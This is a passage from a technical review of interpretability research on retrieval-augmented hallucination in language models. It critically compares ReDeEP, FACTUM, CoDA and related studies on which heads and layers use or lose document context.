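Sun and colleagues built ReDeEP around two scores, one for how much each head contributes from the context and one for how much each layer adds from memory. For the external context score (ECS), ReDeEP takes the 10% of context tokens to which a head attends most. It averages their last-layer vectors and compares the result with the last-layer vector of the generated token n:

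e = average of xⱼ, over the selected context tokens j

ECS = (e · xₙ) / (‖e‖ ‖xₙ‖)

This is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For a given head, a response's ECS is the average over its tokens.

The parametric knowledge score (PKS) measures how much a layer's feed-forward network changes the model's prediction:

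PKS = JSD(q(x before), q(x after))

The two vectors are the residual stream just before and after the feed-forward network, and q uses the logit lens to turn each into probabilities. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical. ReDeEP also averages this score over the response's tokens.

Sun and colleagues call both scores proxies, and each has a limitation. ECS uses the attention weights only to select tokens, so a head that puts 0.60 of its attention on the document gets the same ECS as one that puts 0.01 on it if they select the same tokens. In a 1,000-token document, each head selects 100 tokens and counts them equally, so "1987" makes up a hundredth of the average even if it receives nearly all of the head's attention. A low ECS therefore can't show that a head ignored the document.

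PKS is the same whether the feed-forward network shifts the prediction from "1987" to "1978" or from "1978" to "1987". Feed-forward networks also process information that attention has just brought in from the document, so a high PKS doesn't always mean the model is drawing on memory.

### What ReDeEP found

Sun and colleagues computed both scores for Llama-2-7B-chat's responses in the training split of RAGTruth. In 1,006 of the 1,024 heads, the average ECS was higher in truthful responses than in hallucinated ones. The average PKS was higher in hallucinated responses, most clearly in the later layers. They call the later feed-forward networks whose scores correlate strongly with hallucination "Knowledge FFNs".

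Sun and colleagues also asked whether the heads with the largest differences were copying heads. For each head, they multiplied the model's embedding matrix, the head's value and output matrices, and the model's output matrix. The product shows how attending to a token directly changes the score of every token in the vocabulary. For a copying head, most of the product's eigenvalues should be positive, which roughly means that attending to a token raises that token's own score. Finding the eigenvalues of such a large matrix takes a lot of computation, so they estimated the signs from the matrix's trace (the sum of its diagonal) and from a theorem that limits where eigenvalues can lie.

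Across heads, the copying score had a correlation of 0.41 with the difference in ECS, so copying accounts for about 17% of the variation between heads. Using the absolute value of the trace for the ranking weakens the link further, because a head that lowers the scores of the tokens it attends to could rank as high as one that raises them.

To test for a causal effect, Sun and colleagues replaced the pre-softmax attention scores of the top 32 copying heads with random numbers from a standard normal distribution. As a control, they did the same to the nearest other head in the same layer. They also multiplied the output of the five feed-forward networks most related to hallucination by ten, and compared the effect with that of doing the same in neighbouring layers. In both cases, changing the chosen components disturbed the model's predictions more than changing the controls did.

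Random attention scores keep a head from finding the right passage, but they also move its attention away from the sink at the first token and spread it over the whole text. A head that normally adds little to the residual stream then adds a mixture of information from unrelated tokens. The test shows that the model is sensitive to noise from these heads, but part of the damage may come from that noise rather than from the failure to retrieve the passage. Multiplying a feed-forward network's output by ten is similarly far from anything that happens in normal use.

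### Attended to, then lost

A separate experiment tested more directly whether information was ignored or was read and lost. Sun and colleagues took Llama-2-7B-chat responses containing hallucinations and split each source document into passages. For each hallucinated span, they found the passage with the highest average attention while the model was writing it. In 77.5% of cases, GPT-4o judged that this passage could serve as evidence of the conflict in the response.

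Sun and colleagues conclude that the model usually attends to the right information and loses it later. They suggest that some heads may suppress what the copying heads retrieve. The result suggests that ignoring the document was the less common failure, but how much less common depends on the judge, GPT-4o. It was shown the conflicting span and the reason it was wrong, and it might accept any passage on the same subject. Sun and colleagues report no rate for randomly chosen passages, which would show how often GPT-4o accepts a passage by default. If a document has only three passages, random attention would find the right one a third of the time.

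The experiment also can't distinguish information that was lost from information that was outweighed, because the model attends to the right passage in both cases. Separating the two would require tracking the correct answer through the layers after the heads have attended to it.

In another comparison, they asked the model the same questions without documents and kept the truthful responses that it could also produce unaided. These had higher context scores and lower parametric knowledge scores (PKS) than the hallucinated responses. One might expect the opposite if PKS simply measured how much a model knows. However, the comparison was between truthful responses to familiar questions and hallucinated responses, so it can't separate the effect of familiarity from that of being right. To study how memory outweighs context, one would need hallucinated responses to questions for which the model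 had a competing answer in memory.

The correction method, AARF, acts on lost and outweighed information at the same time. While the model writes, ReDeEP computes a hallucination score for each token:

score = α × (sum of PKS over chosen layers) − β × (sum of ECS over chosen heads)

If the score passes a threshold, AARF multiplies the output of the copying heads by a number above 1 (5 on RAGTruth) and that of the Knowledge FFNs by a number below 1 (0.2 on RAGTruth). GPT-4o judged the resulting responses more truthful overall than the models' ordinary ones. Because AARF changes both kinds of component at once, the improvement doesn't show which of them caused the errors.

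### How much of the difference belongs to particular heads

If ECS were unrelated to grounding and the heads were independent, about 512 of the 1,024 heads would have scored higher in truthful responses. The actual number was 1,006, which is strong evidence that the two groups of responses differ. But because the difference appears in 98% of heads, it does little to show where the failure occurs.

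ECS makes such agreement likely because all 1,024 comparisons use the same last-layer vector for the generated token. Only the selected context tokens vary, and different selections of 100 tokens from one document will often have similar averages. If a response drifts from the document's subject, its similarity to almost any selection will fall, and nearly all heads will appear to have failed at once.

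A researcher could remove the shared part by subtracting the average over all heads from each head's ECS. If a head's score is 0.06 lower in hallucinated responses and the average head's is 0.05 lower, only 0.01 is specific to that head. A researcher could also replace the tokens that a head selects with a random 10% of the document. If the random tokens separated hallucinated responses from the others just as well, the head's attention would have added nothing to the result. This objection applies less to the correlation with copying, because adding the same amount to every head's difference doesn't change a correlation.

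The mixture of tasks in RAGTruth could also produce a shared difference. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) notes that annotators found hallucinations in 86% of Llama-2-7B's business descriptions, compared with 52% of its answers and 46% of its summaries. The prompts for the business descriptions contain JSON data, while the other prompts contain prose. A simple classifier could recognise the JSON task perfectly from the last-layer vector of a single token, and ECS uses vectors from the same layer.

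Dubanowska and colleagues therefore tested ReDeEP on each task separately. The table shows its AUROC.

| Responses | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business descriptions | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Answers to questions | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| News summaries | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| All three together | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.75 |

For every model, the AUROC is higher on the whole dataset than on any single task. Pooling the tasks adds pairs such as a hallucinated business description and a truthful summary, which a detector can rank correctly by recognising the task. A rule that labels every business description hallucinated and everything else truthful reached an AUROC of 0.71 for Llama-2-7B, nearly as high as ReDeEP's 0.73.

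Sun and colleagues compared the heads on the same mixture of tasks, so the difference in 1,006 heads may partly reflect the difference between JSON and prose. Repeating the comparison within each task would settle this. The task mixture could also have affected PKS, since predicting text from structured data may require different changes in the feed-forward networks.

ReDeEP's settings also give little support for a precise location. The version that scores single tokens used one copying head and ten feed-forward networks for Llama-2-7B on RAGTruth. For Llama-3-8B it used three heads and 30 of the 32 feed-forward networks, so it can't be said to rely on late layers in particular. For Llama-2-7B, ECS alone reached an AUROC of 0.723 and PKS alone 0.695. Combining them gave 0.733, only 0.01 more than ECS alone.

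### Where the figure of 0.49 comes from

Bazarova and colleagues later ran ReDeEP on Mistral-7B as a baseline for their own detector, TOHA. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require information from several documents, ReDeEP's AUROC averaged 0.49 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.04, which is indistinguishable from guessing. With Llama-2-13B, it scored 0.62 on the same questions. Sun and colleagues had tested neither HotpotQA nor Mistral.

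There is some evidence that ReDeEP's poor results are not due to poor implementation by researchers with competing methods. On the whole of RAGTruth, Bazarova and colleagues obtained scores of 0.68 for Llama-2-7B and 0.77 for Llama-2-13B with ReDeEP, only about 0.05 below the original figures. When they tested parts of the dataset separately, the scores fell much as they did for Dubanowska and colleagues, to 0.54 on questions and 0.52 on news summaries for Llama-2-7B.

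ReDeEP did better in some other tests, scoring 0.72 on conversational questions with Llama-2-7B, for example. Its results depend heavily on the choice of heads, layers and weights. When Dubanowska and colleagues chose these settings on RAGTruth and tested Llama-3-8B on Dolly, another dataset with supporting documents, the AUROC was 0.50. Choosing them on Dolly itself gave 0.62.

Like ReDeEP, simple classifiers on the model's hidden states scored close to chance when Dubanowska and colleagues moved them between datasets. Within each of RAGTruth's three tasks, however, they scored between 0.64 and 0.69 for Llama-2-7B, higher than ReDeEP. The hidden states therefore contain some information about hallucination that ReDeEP's two scores don't capture.

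### Wrong citations show a different pattern

Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026), in *FACTUM*, challenge the idea that strong feed-forward updates are a sign of trouble. They study citations, where a model can state a correct fact but cite a source that doesn't support it. In their example, the model correctly gives a standard dose of 100 mg, but the source it cites gives a different dose.

They had Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B write long reports from up to 15 documents and measured the models' internal state at the digit of each citation, such as the "2" in "[Source: 2]". Llama-3.1-70B judged whether each cited document supported the sentence. On 100 of these judgements, its agreement with people was 0.68 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 3B model produced 208 correct and 93 wrong citations, and the 8B model 465 correct and 107 wrong ones.

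FACTUM uses four scores. The first resembles ECS but weights all context tokens by their attention instead of selecting 10% of them. Another is simply the attention weight on the first token of the prompt. The other two describe the vectors that a layer adds to the residual stream:

force = ‖v_ffn‖

alignment = (v_attn · v_ffn) / (‖v_attn‖ ‖v_ffn‖)

Here v_ffn is the feed-forward network's update and v_attn is the combined update from the layer's heads. Force is the length of the feed-forward update, and alignment shows whether the two updates point in the same direction.

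Dassen and colleagues designed these scores partly to address weaknesses they saw in ReDeEP. They consider the logit lens an unreliable view of the residual stream, so they measure the update's length instead. They also object that ECS covers the whole prompt, including the first token, but the formula Sun and colleagues published counts only the retrieved context. The first FACTUM score still compares last-layer vectors, so it can have the same shared component across heads as ECS.

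The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong citations. All rows except the last use logistic regression.

| Input | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP's two scores | 0.668 | 0.536 |
| FACTUM's context score and force | 0.676 | 0.677 |
| All four FACTUM scores | 0.715 | 0.737 |
| Perplexity (the model's uncertainty about its text) | 0.638 | 0.670 |

FACTUM's advantage over ReDeEP's scores is large for the 8B model and modest for the 3B model. For the 8B model, FACTUM's detector found 69% of the wrong citations, but two-thirds of the citations it flagged were false alarms.

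In both models, correct citations had stronger feed-forward updates and more attention to the first token. In the 3B model, the context score and the alignment were also higher for correct citations. In the 8B model, the context score gave no consistent result, and the alignment was lower for correct citations in the best classifier. Dassen and colleagues infer that attention and feed-forward networks reinforce each other in the smaller model but contribute different information in the larger one.

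That change is hard to attribute to model size. The analysis used all heads and layers of the 3B model but only the most informative 25% of the 8B model's. It then reduced each score to the single feature, such as an average or a slope across layers, that best predicted the labels. Even within the 8B model, alignment was higher for correct citations with two of the classifiers and lower with the third. The choice of components and features could therefore produce a reversal even if both models cite in the same way. Two models are also too few to establish a trend.

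### Why ReDeEP and FACTUM can both be right

The two methods measure different things, so their findings on feed-forward networks may be compatible even though they look contradictory. If "1987" already has a probability of 0.99, a long update in its favour barely changes the prediction, so force is high and PKS is close to zero. When "1987" and "1978" are nearly tied, even a short update can change which of them leads, so force is low and PKS is high. Correct responses could therefore have long updates that confirm the prediction, while hallucinated ones have updates that change it.

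The tokens also differ. A model may remember a year from training, but it can't have learned there which document in a new prompt would be number 2. A strong feed-forward update at the citation digit may reflect confidence about the fact in the sentence, as Dassen and colleagues propose, or it may be part of processing the document numbers. Neither explanation contradicts the idea that a remembered year can outweigh one in the document.

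The results on the first token conflict in a similar way. Dassen and colleagues found more attention to it in correct citations, whereas the heads that Bazarova and colleagues selected often attended more to it in hallucinated answers. But Bazarova and colleagues selected only a few heads, many of them copying heads, while FACTUM combines many heads in each layer. Other heads may attend to the first token because the task doesn't need them.

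Dassen and colleagues interpret attention to the first token as a sign that the model is combining information from its sources. But a head that attends more to the first token usually adds less to the residual stream, so higher attention to it in correct citations could also mean that irrelevant heads interfere less. Measuring the length of each head's output vector would help decide between these explanations.

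### The right answer just below the top

Evidence for the outweighed case comes from the model's final probabilities. Huang and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B questions with documents that contained the answers, and collected 500 correct and 500 incorrect responses from each of six datasets. For each incorrect response, they checked how highly the model had ranked the first token of the right answer when it began to respond.

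That token ranked second to fourth in 43% of cases and within the top ten in 66%. Huang and colleagues conclude that the model often identifies the relevant part of the context but gives it too little probability. The model's top token also had a lower average probability in incorrect responses (0.25) than in correct ones (0.41).

They also point to the small gap in probability between the right token and the top one, which averaged 0.14 when the right token ranked second to fourth. This adds little to the argument, because the gap can't exceed the top token's probability. Even when the right token ranked below thirtieth, which suggests that the model gave it almost no probability, the average gap was only 0.24.

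The ranks are better evidence, though some of the near misses may not be failures of grounding. Huang and colleagues counted a response as correct only if it matched the reference answer exactly. If the model wrote "in 1987" instead of "1987", the response would count as wrong and the right token might well rank second. A token can also rank high for reasons unrelated to the document, because the model remembers it or because answers often begin with it. Comparing its rank with and without the document would show how much the document contributed.

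Their method, Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding, uses attention to promote such tokens:

new score = P + α × H × U

P is the token's original probability, and H is the model's uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 1. U is the token's share of the attention within the context, combined over ten heads, and is zero for tokens outside the model's own top ten. The factor α is 2 for base models and 4 for chat models. Suppose "1978" has a probability of 0.40 and "1987" has 0.30, H is 0.3, α is 2, and U is 0.8 for "1987" and zero for "1978". The method adds 2 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.48 to "1987", raising it to 0.78, so the model now answers "1987".

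For Llama-2-7B, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 43.1% to 49.3% on average across seven datasets. On NQ-Swap, where the documents contain altered answers that contradict what the model may have learned, it rose from 36.0% to 53.1%. The chat version improved much less, from 57.8% to 58.4% on average and from 68.0% to 69.5% on NQ-Swap. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the chat models' greater certainty, which makes their answers harder for the method to change.

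The improvement on NQ-Swap suggests that in many of the base model's errors, some heads had attended to the right token and it was already among the ten most likely, so the model had not ignored it. But the method carries information directly from the attention weights to the output, so it can correct an answer whether the intermediate layers had weakened the right token or strengthened a competing one. Its success therefore doesn't show at which layer the answer went wrong.

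## What has been reported about the late layers

Several studies have looked for the layers in which a model uses its context or fails to, and most point to the second half of the model. The results described so far vary more. Lookback Lens worked best with layers 13 to 20 of 32, and van Dijk found the largest difference for Llama in the middle layers. The feed-forward scores in ReDeEP differed most in the later layers, and Jalilifard and colleagues found that the last layer stood out. These results can all be correct because the studies measured different things.

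### Where ungrounded tokens diverge

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CoDA*, compared grounded and ungrounded tokens layer by layer in models of the Llama family. They studied errors that occur even though the retrieved text is accurate and sufficient. For each token they computed ReDeEP's two scores, the external context score (ECS) and the parametric knowledge score (PKS), normalised them, and added them up from the first layer:

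cumulative ratio at layer l = Σ PKS / (Σ PKS + Σ ECS), over layers 1 to l

Shi and colleagues interpret a high ratio as a sign that knowledge from training outweighs the context. In the early layers, the average ratio was nearly the same for grounded and ungrounded tokens. The difference rose sharply in what they call the mid-to-late layers and then levelled off. They conclude that hallucinations form in a small group of layers where attention doesn't favour the relevant evidence strongly enough.

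Their correction method, CoDA, changes the attention in those layers while the model writes. In each one, it finds the context tokens that receive the most attention on average over all heads. For each head, it then compares every token's value vector with the values of those tokens and multiplies the attention weight on the token by

factor = α + (2 − 2α) × σ(τ × (s − 0.5))

Here s is the similarity, rescaled to between 0 and 1, σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, τ sets how steeply it rises, and α is the smallest possible factor. A token with a similarity of 0.5 keeps its weight. If α is 0.6, the factor stays between 0.6 and 1.4. The method aims to make ordinary heads behave more like copying heads without changing the feed-forward networks.

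On HotpotQA, CoDA raised the share of facts in the answers that were supported by the context from 60.3% to 73.1%. ReDeEP's correction method reached 68.4%. On five other question sets, CoDA's gain over the unmodified model ranged from 1.3 percentage points on TriviaQA to 14.2 on SearchQA.

Strengthening the chosen layers' attention to the evidence helps, at least in Llama models, but it doesn't follow that the errors began in those layers. Shi and colleagues did not apply the same change to other layers for comparison, and the gain might have been as large there.

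### Where models retrieve the answer

CoDA compares grounded text with ungrounded text. Most other evidence for late layers concerns where a model gets its answer when it uses the context.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, first looked for the context sentence that a response depends on. They removed one sentence at a time, fed the same response back into the model, and measured how much the probabilities of its tokens changed. They took the sentence whose removal changed these probabilities most as the key sentence. With Qwen2-1.5B, which has 28 layers, this method identified the right sentence in 84.1% of cases on TyDi QA, where contexts have about five sentences, and in 60.6% on MuSiQue, where they have about 94.

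They then compared each head's output with and without the key sentence, using the logit lens to turn the output into probabilities:

head score = Σ JSD(p with the sentence, p without it), over all response tokens

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which the PKS also uses. In Qwen2-1.5B, the heads with the highest scores on TyDi QA were mostly in the higher layers, and the pattern was similar for most other combinations of model and dataset. Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, also had some high-scoring heads in lower layers on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two datasets whose questions require combining several passages.

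Li and colleagues checked the ranking of heads by masking the top ten. This changed the response's probabilities by 2.23 on the same measure, compared with 1.53 for ten random heads. The random result varied by 0.76 in either direction, so masking some random sets probably had about as much effect as masking the top ten. The ranking of layers also agreed with a second ranking, based on how far each layer moves the prediction towards the response. But they compared each ranking with an average of the two, which makes some agreement inevitable.

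Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025), in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, used relevance propagation. This method starts from the answer token's final score and works backwards through the model, dividing the score at each step among the components that produced it. A head therefore gets credit for both its direct and indirect contributions.

They sorted the heads by comparing each head's relevance in two settings. In one, a document contained an altered answer, and they traced the score of that answer. In the other, the model had no document and answered correctly from memory. The 100 heads with the largest difference in favour of the document are the in-context heads, and the 100 at the other end are the parametric heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the in-context heads clustered in the middle layers and the parametric heads were in the early and late layers. Mistral-7B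 and Gemma 2 9B had much the same structure.

They then measured separately how much relevance heads drew from the question and from the answer in the document. Suppose the document says that the boxer Mike Tyson was a firefighter, and the question asks about his occupation. Relevance from the question peaked in the middle layers, while relevance from words like "firefighter" peaked in deeper ones. The late layers would then contain both heads that retrieve "firefighter" from the document and heads that supply "boxer" from memory. If so, a conflict between the two answers would tend to show up late even when nothing is wrong with the late layers in particular.

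Retrieval can also take several steps. In *AttentionRetriever*, Fu, Do and colleagues (2026) give the example of a question about the population of Chicago at the time of the Great Fire. The model must first find the passage that dates the fire to 1871 and then look for the population in that year. To see in which layers this happens, they measured the attention from the question's tokens to each paragraph of the text. For each layer, they averaged the weights over all heads, scored each paragraph by the highest weight on any of its tokens, and ranked the paragraphs by score.

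In tests of Llama-3.2-3B (28 layers), Qwen2.5-3B (36) and Mistral-7B (32) on MuSiQue, only certain layers ranked the right paragraphs near the top, most of them in the second half of the model. Earlier layers tended to favour the paragraph needed for the first reasoning step, and later layers tended to favour the paragraphs for steps that depend on it. This trend comes from smooth curves fitted to ranks that vary widely from layer to layer, so it is better evidence for the order of the steps than for the exact layers where they occur.

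This order can confound comparisons between grounded and ungrounded responses. Multi-step questions are presumably harder, so the ungrounded group probably contains more of them. If they also rely on later layers, the difference in questions will make the two groups differ in the late layers even if no head has failed.

Fu and colleagues also hid a sentence in documents of about 100,000 tokens. In Llama-3.2-3B, the number of heads that attended most to this sentence did not fall when it was in the middle of the document, where models often overlook information. This fits Sun and colleagues' finding that models often attend to the right passage and then lose the information in it.

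Two experiments that changed the model's computation also point to the second half of the layers. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, and found that two groups of layers in the second half were both necessary and sufficient for extracting an entity's name from the text. Layers in the first half contributed only indirectly, by consistently attending to the same token position.

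*What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) tested models on documents with altered facts. Scrambling a part of the residual stream that the output matrix barely responds to, in layers 20 to 23, made the models prefer the document's answer less often but changed their recall of facts from training little. However, scrambling a different part of the stream in the early layers could also make Llama follow the document less, sometimes by more than the main intervention did. The paper attributes this to the loss of information about word order. The context may have its most specific effect in the late layers, but damage in early layers can prevent the model from using it at all.

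### How much the top layers need the context

*Attend First, Consolidate Later* found that disrupting the document's tokens in the late layers often does little harm, although it should hurt if models retrieve answers late. The experiments skipped attention and also changed the vectors of all tokens before the current one in three ways. One replaced the vectors at a chosen layer with random ones of the same length. Another froze them, so that all later layers attended to the vectors from that layer. The third swapped in vectors from another prompt, for example those for "France" in place of "Italy" in a question about Italy's capital.

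The models answered "Paris" when the swap took place in the lower two-thirds of the layers and "Rome" when it took place in the top third. By the top third, the information about the country had evidently reached the position where the model writes its answer. On the full set of 194 capitals, freezing barely hurt performance from about layer 15 of 32 onward, and random vectors barely hurt it from about layers 20 to 25 onward.

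Those questions came without a document. The closest test of grounding used SQuAD, which supplies a paragraph containing the answer, and the models were less robust on it. Llama-2-7B matched its normal score with frozen vectors from about layer 20 and with random vectors from layers 25 to 27. Yi-6B tolerated freezing from layer 25, but its score never fully recovered with random vectors. Mistral-7B needed normal vectors up to layer 30 even in the freezing test. On news summaries, random vectors clearly lowered the scores of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, even near the top layer.

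This may be because naming a capital takes a single fact, which the model can move to the answer position once, while a summary needs new material from the article for almost every phrase.

If accuracy holds up when the document is frozen, the model doesn't need to process the document further, but it may still be reading from it. A late head can attend to a document frozen at layer 20 and copy a year from it, because the year's vector is still available. Random vectors remove the document's content, but they also remove the content of the question and the instructions, so a drop in accuracy can't be attributed to the document alone.

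The SQuAD results conflict less with the retrieval studies than the paper's title suggests. A model that retrieves its answer around layer 22 of 32 and no longer needs the document after layer 27 would fit both.

The pattern is different in models that describe pictures, where the picture is the context. In *SAGE*, Shukla and Kira (2026) used 500 photographs with boxes drawn around the objects. They measured how well the attention from each object's name to the parts of the image overlapped with that object's box. The overlap was largest in the middle layers, where attention was also most concentrated. Attention was spread widely in the early layers, and the overlap fell again in the later ones. Shukla and Kira suggest that the later layers mainly process language.

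Another explanation is possible if the weights come from the step at which the object's name is already part of the input. The late layers are then preparing the next word. After writing "dog", a model may be about to write "is running", which needs less attention to the dog's outline. Measuring one step earlier, when the model is choosing the word "dog", would test this. The analysis also used only objects that were in the picture, so it doesn't show which layers differ when a model names an object that isn't there.

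### How the measure shapes the profile

A profile across layers depends on the statistic as well as the model. CoDA's cumulative ratio, for example, carries differences from earlier layers forward. Suppose that PKS and ECS add up to 1 in every layer of a 32-layer model, and that PKS is always 0.5 except for ungrounded tokens in layers 9 to 12, where it is 0.9.

| Layer | Difference in PKS at this layer | Difference in cumulative ratio |
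|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 24 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 32 | 0 | 0.05 |

The two kinds of token behave identically from layer 13 on, but the cumulative ratio still separates them at layer 32 because it includes the earlier layers. Plotting each layer's difference separately avoids this problem.

Under the example's assumptions, the plateau in CoDA would mean that every later layer adds a difference about as large as the gap itself. If the later layers no longer differed, the gap would shrink, as it does in the table. Shi and colleagues instead take the plateau to mean that the separation is complete.

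The sharp rise before the plateau is harder to dismiss, because the cumulative ratio understates differences in late layers. A difference of 0.4 in a single layer moves the ratio by 0.1 at layer 4 but by only 0.0125 at layer 32. The scores do change in those layers, but it is less clear what the change reflects, because ECS compares vectors from the last layer even when it describes an earlier one, and PKS relies on the logit lens.

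The logit lens is biased towards late layers, because training has fitted the output matrix to the vectors that leave the last layer, and it can miss what happens earlier. When Qwen2-1.5B was asked how many wings a mosquito has, it answered two. Li and colleagues used the logit lens to follow this answer through layers 21 to 28, and several words, including "wings", appeared in Chinese before they appeared in English. Someone tracking only the English word would conclude that the model arrived at it later than it did.

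*What LLMs Do in the Shadows* provides an even clearer case. The information scrambled in that paper affected whether the models followed the document, but the logit lens would hardly detect it because it lies in directions that the output matrix barely responds to.

In the mosquito example, the feed-forward networks in the last few layers raised the probability of the right words. This is another reason not to treat a large PKS in the late layers as a sign that memory is overriding the document, although Qwen2-1.5B may well have given the right number of wings without the document.

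Two other features of the head scores in this study affect the profile. Li and colleagues normalise each head's output before applying the output matrix, so a head that adds almost nothing to the residual stream can score as high as one that adds a lot. Removing a sentence also changes the input of every head that comes after the first one to use it. Suppose a single head in layer 12 copies the year from the key sentence to the answer position. Without the sentence, heads in layers 13 to 28 receive a different vector at that position and their outputs change, so they can score high even if none of them attends to the document.

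Relevance propagation avoids some of these problems because it traces contributions instead of differences. It also shows that attention and contribution can differ widely. When Kahardipraja and colleagues masked 20 of their in-context heads in Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell about as much as when they masked 100 heads chosen by attention weight. So a layer could stand out in a plot of attention but contribute little to the answer.

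But the *Atlas* counts only positive relevance, meaning contributions that raise the answer's score, so it would leave out a late head that suppresses the document's answer. This is a considerable gap for studying failures, because Sun and colleagues suspected that such heads cause some hallucinations.

### What "late" refers to

The word "late" covers a wide range of depths in these studies. Fu and colleagues refer to the second half of the model, and *Attend First, Consolidate Later* refers to the top 30% to 50%. Layers 20 to 23 are all in the last third of a 28-layer model, but layers 20 and 21 are in the middle third of a 32-layer model. Some papers also number layers from 0, which lowers each layer number by one.

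| Study | Models (layers) | Measure | Task | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Llama-2-7B (32), Llama-2-13B (40), Llama-3-8B (32) | cumulative ratio of PKS and ECS | grounded and ungrounded tokens with accurate documents | gap opens in mid-to-late layers and stays |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2-1.5B (28), Gemma 2 2B (26) and two larger models | change in a head's logit-lens output without the key sentence | questions about documents | mostly higher layers, some lower ones in Gemma 2 2B |
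| Kahardipraja and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B (32), Mistral-7B (32), Gemma 2 9B (42) | relevance traced back from the answer | questions with altered documents | question in the middle, answer deeper |
| Fu and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B (28), Qwen2.5-3B (36), Mistral-7B (32) | attention from question to paragraphs | multi-step questions | mostly second half |
| *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* | Qwen3-8B (36) | isolating groups of layers | copying names | two groups in the second half |
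| *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* | Llama and Qwen models | scrambling part of the residual stream | documents that contradict memory | layers 20 to 23 |
| *Attend First, Consolidate Later* | Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, Yi-6B (32 each) | random vectors for earlier tokens | questions about a paragraph | little effect in the top 15% to 20% of Llama-2-7B, some effect throughout in the others |
| Shukla and Kira | vision-language models | overlap of attention with an object's box | describing photographs | middle |

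Most of the studies of text find that the second half of the model matters for retrieving an answer, but their findings about the last few layers are much less consistent. CoDA provides the strongest evidence that failures specifically arise in the late layers, but that evidence comes from one family of models and from scores that are hard to tie to a layer.

### Interpreting a late gap in new data

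Suppose a researcher measures attention to the document in Llama-2-7B-chat and finds that in layers 22 to 32 it averages 0.12 in grounded responses and 0.08 in ungrounded ones, with no difference in earlier layers. The obvious explanation is that the late heads failed to retrieve the answer. The researcher can test this by looking only at the step where the model chooses its first wrong token, and then measuring attention to the supporting sentence alone. If that attention is just as high in ungrounded responses, the heads located the supporting sentence, and the gap comes from attention to the rest of the document.

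A failure in the earlier layers may also have caused the late heads to attend to the wrong place. In the Chicago example, a model that never found the year of the fire would have nothing to look up in the later layers. The researcher can apply the ranking by Fu and colleagues to the question's tokens to find the layer where the right paragraph first falls behind in the ungrounded cases. If that is layer 12, the gap from layer 22 onwards is probably a consequence. Separating single-step from multi-step questions before comparing the groups also shows whether the gap only reflects a different mix of questions.

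The model may also have had a competing answer in memory. This is a likely explanation if the gap appears only where the wrong answer matches the one the model gives without the document. Even then, the attention weights don't show whether the low attention was a cause or an effect of the model relying on memory.

Some gaps in the late layers have little to do with the document. If attention to the document falls by 0.04 while attention to the first token rises by 0.04, the heads may have been less active. Multiplying each attention weight by the length of the token's value vector gives a better idea of how much information from the document was lost.

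The early layers show no gap, but this is weak evidence that they worked normally, because the figures are averages over 32 heads. The researcher also needs to compare the early heads one by one.

Finally, the researcher can adapt the test from *Attend First, Consolidate Later* to find out whether the late attention was needed. For the grounded responses, the researcher replaces the vectors of the document's tokens, but not those of the question, with random ones from layer 22 onwards. If the model still gives the right answers, it had already drawn the necessary information from the document by layer 21, and too little attention in the layers above is unlikely to explain the failures.

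## Testing by intervention whether a head matters

In the invented example, 12 heads of Llama-2-7B-chat attended less to the document when an answer was ungrounded, even after matching and on new documents. The model might still answer just as well without these heads, and only an intervention can show whether it would. Interventions take longer than measuring attention, so researchers usually narrow down the candidates with faster measurements first. The table lists evidence about a head's role from weakest to strongest.

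| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | how much weight the head gives a token | how much information the head copies from it |
| Weight times the size of the copied vector | how much the token adds to the head's output | whether the addition favours the right answer |
| Contribution to the output word | how far the head directly raises the answer's score | what later layers do with the head's output |
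| Masking | whether grounded answers depend on the head | why other answers fail |
| Patching | whether the head's output from a grounded run can repair a failure | whether the head was at fault or earlier layers misled it |

### The dispute over attention as explanation

In 2019, researchers argued over whether attention weights explain a model's output. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mainly studied recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text word by word, with a single set of attention weights on top. For one negative film review, the model's attention weight was highest on the word "waste". Jain and Wallace found other weights that were highest on "was" and left the prediction the same. Across their datasets, the model's weights also correlated only weakly with other measures of a word's importance, such as the effect of deleting it.

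Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the alternative weights did not come from any trained model, and that a second possible explanation doesn't disprove the first. They also forced models to attend evenly to all words. On two sets of news texts this barely reduced performance, so attention had hardly mattered there. When the task was recognising diabetes from hospital records, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.775 to 0.706. A simpler model that saw each word in isolation scored 0.753 on this task with the learned weights and 0.404 with even ones, so the learned weights contained information about which words mattered.

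Serrano and Smith (2019) took a middle position in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, finding that attention predicts importance, but noisily and with many exceptions. Researchers now generally treat attention weights as a reasonable starting point but insufficient evidence of an effect. For example, in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) call a head's share of attention on an image merely correlational and measure the head's effect separately.

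### How much a head copies, and in which direction

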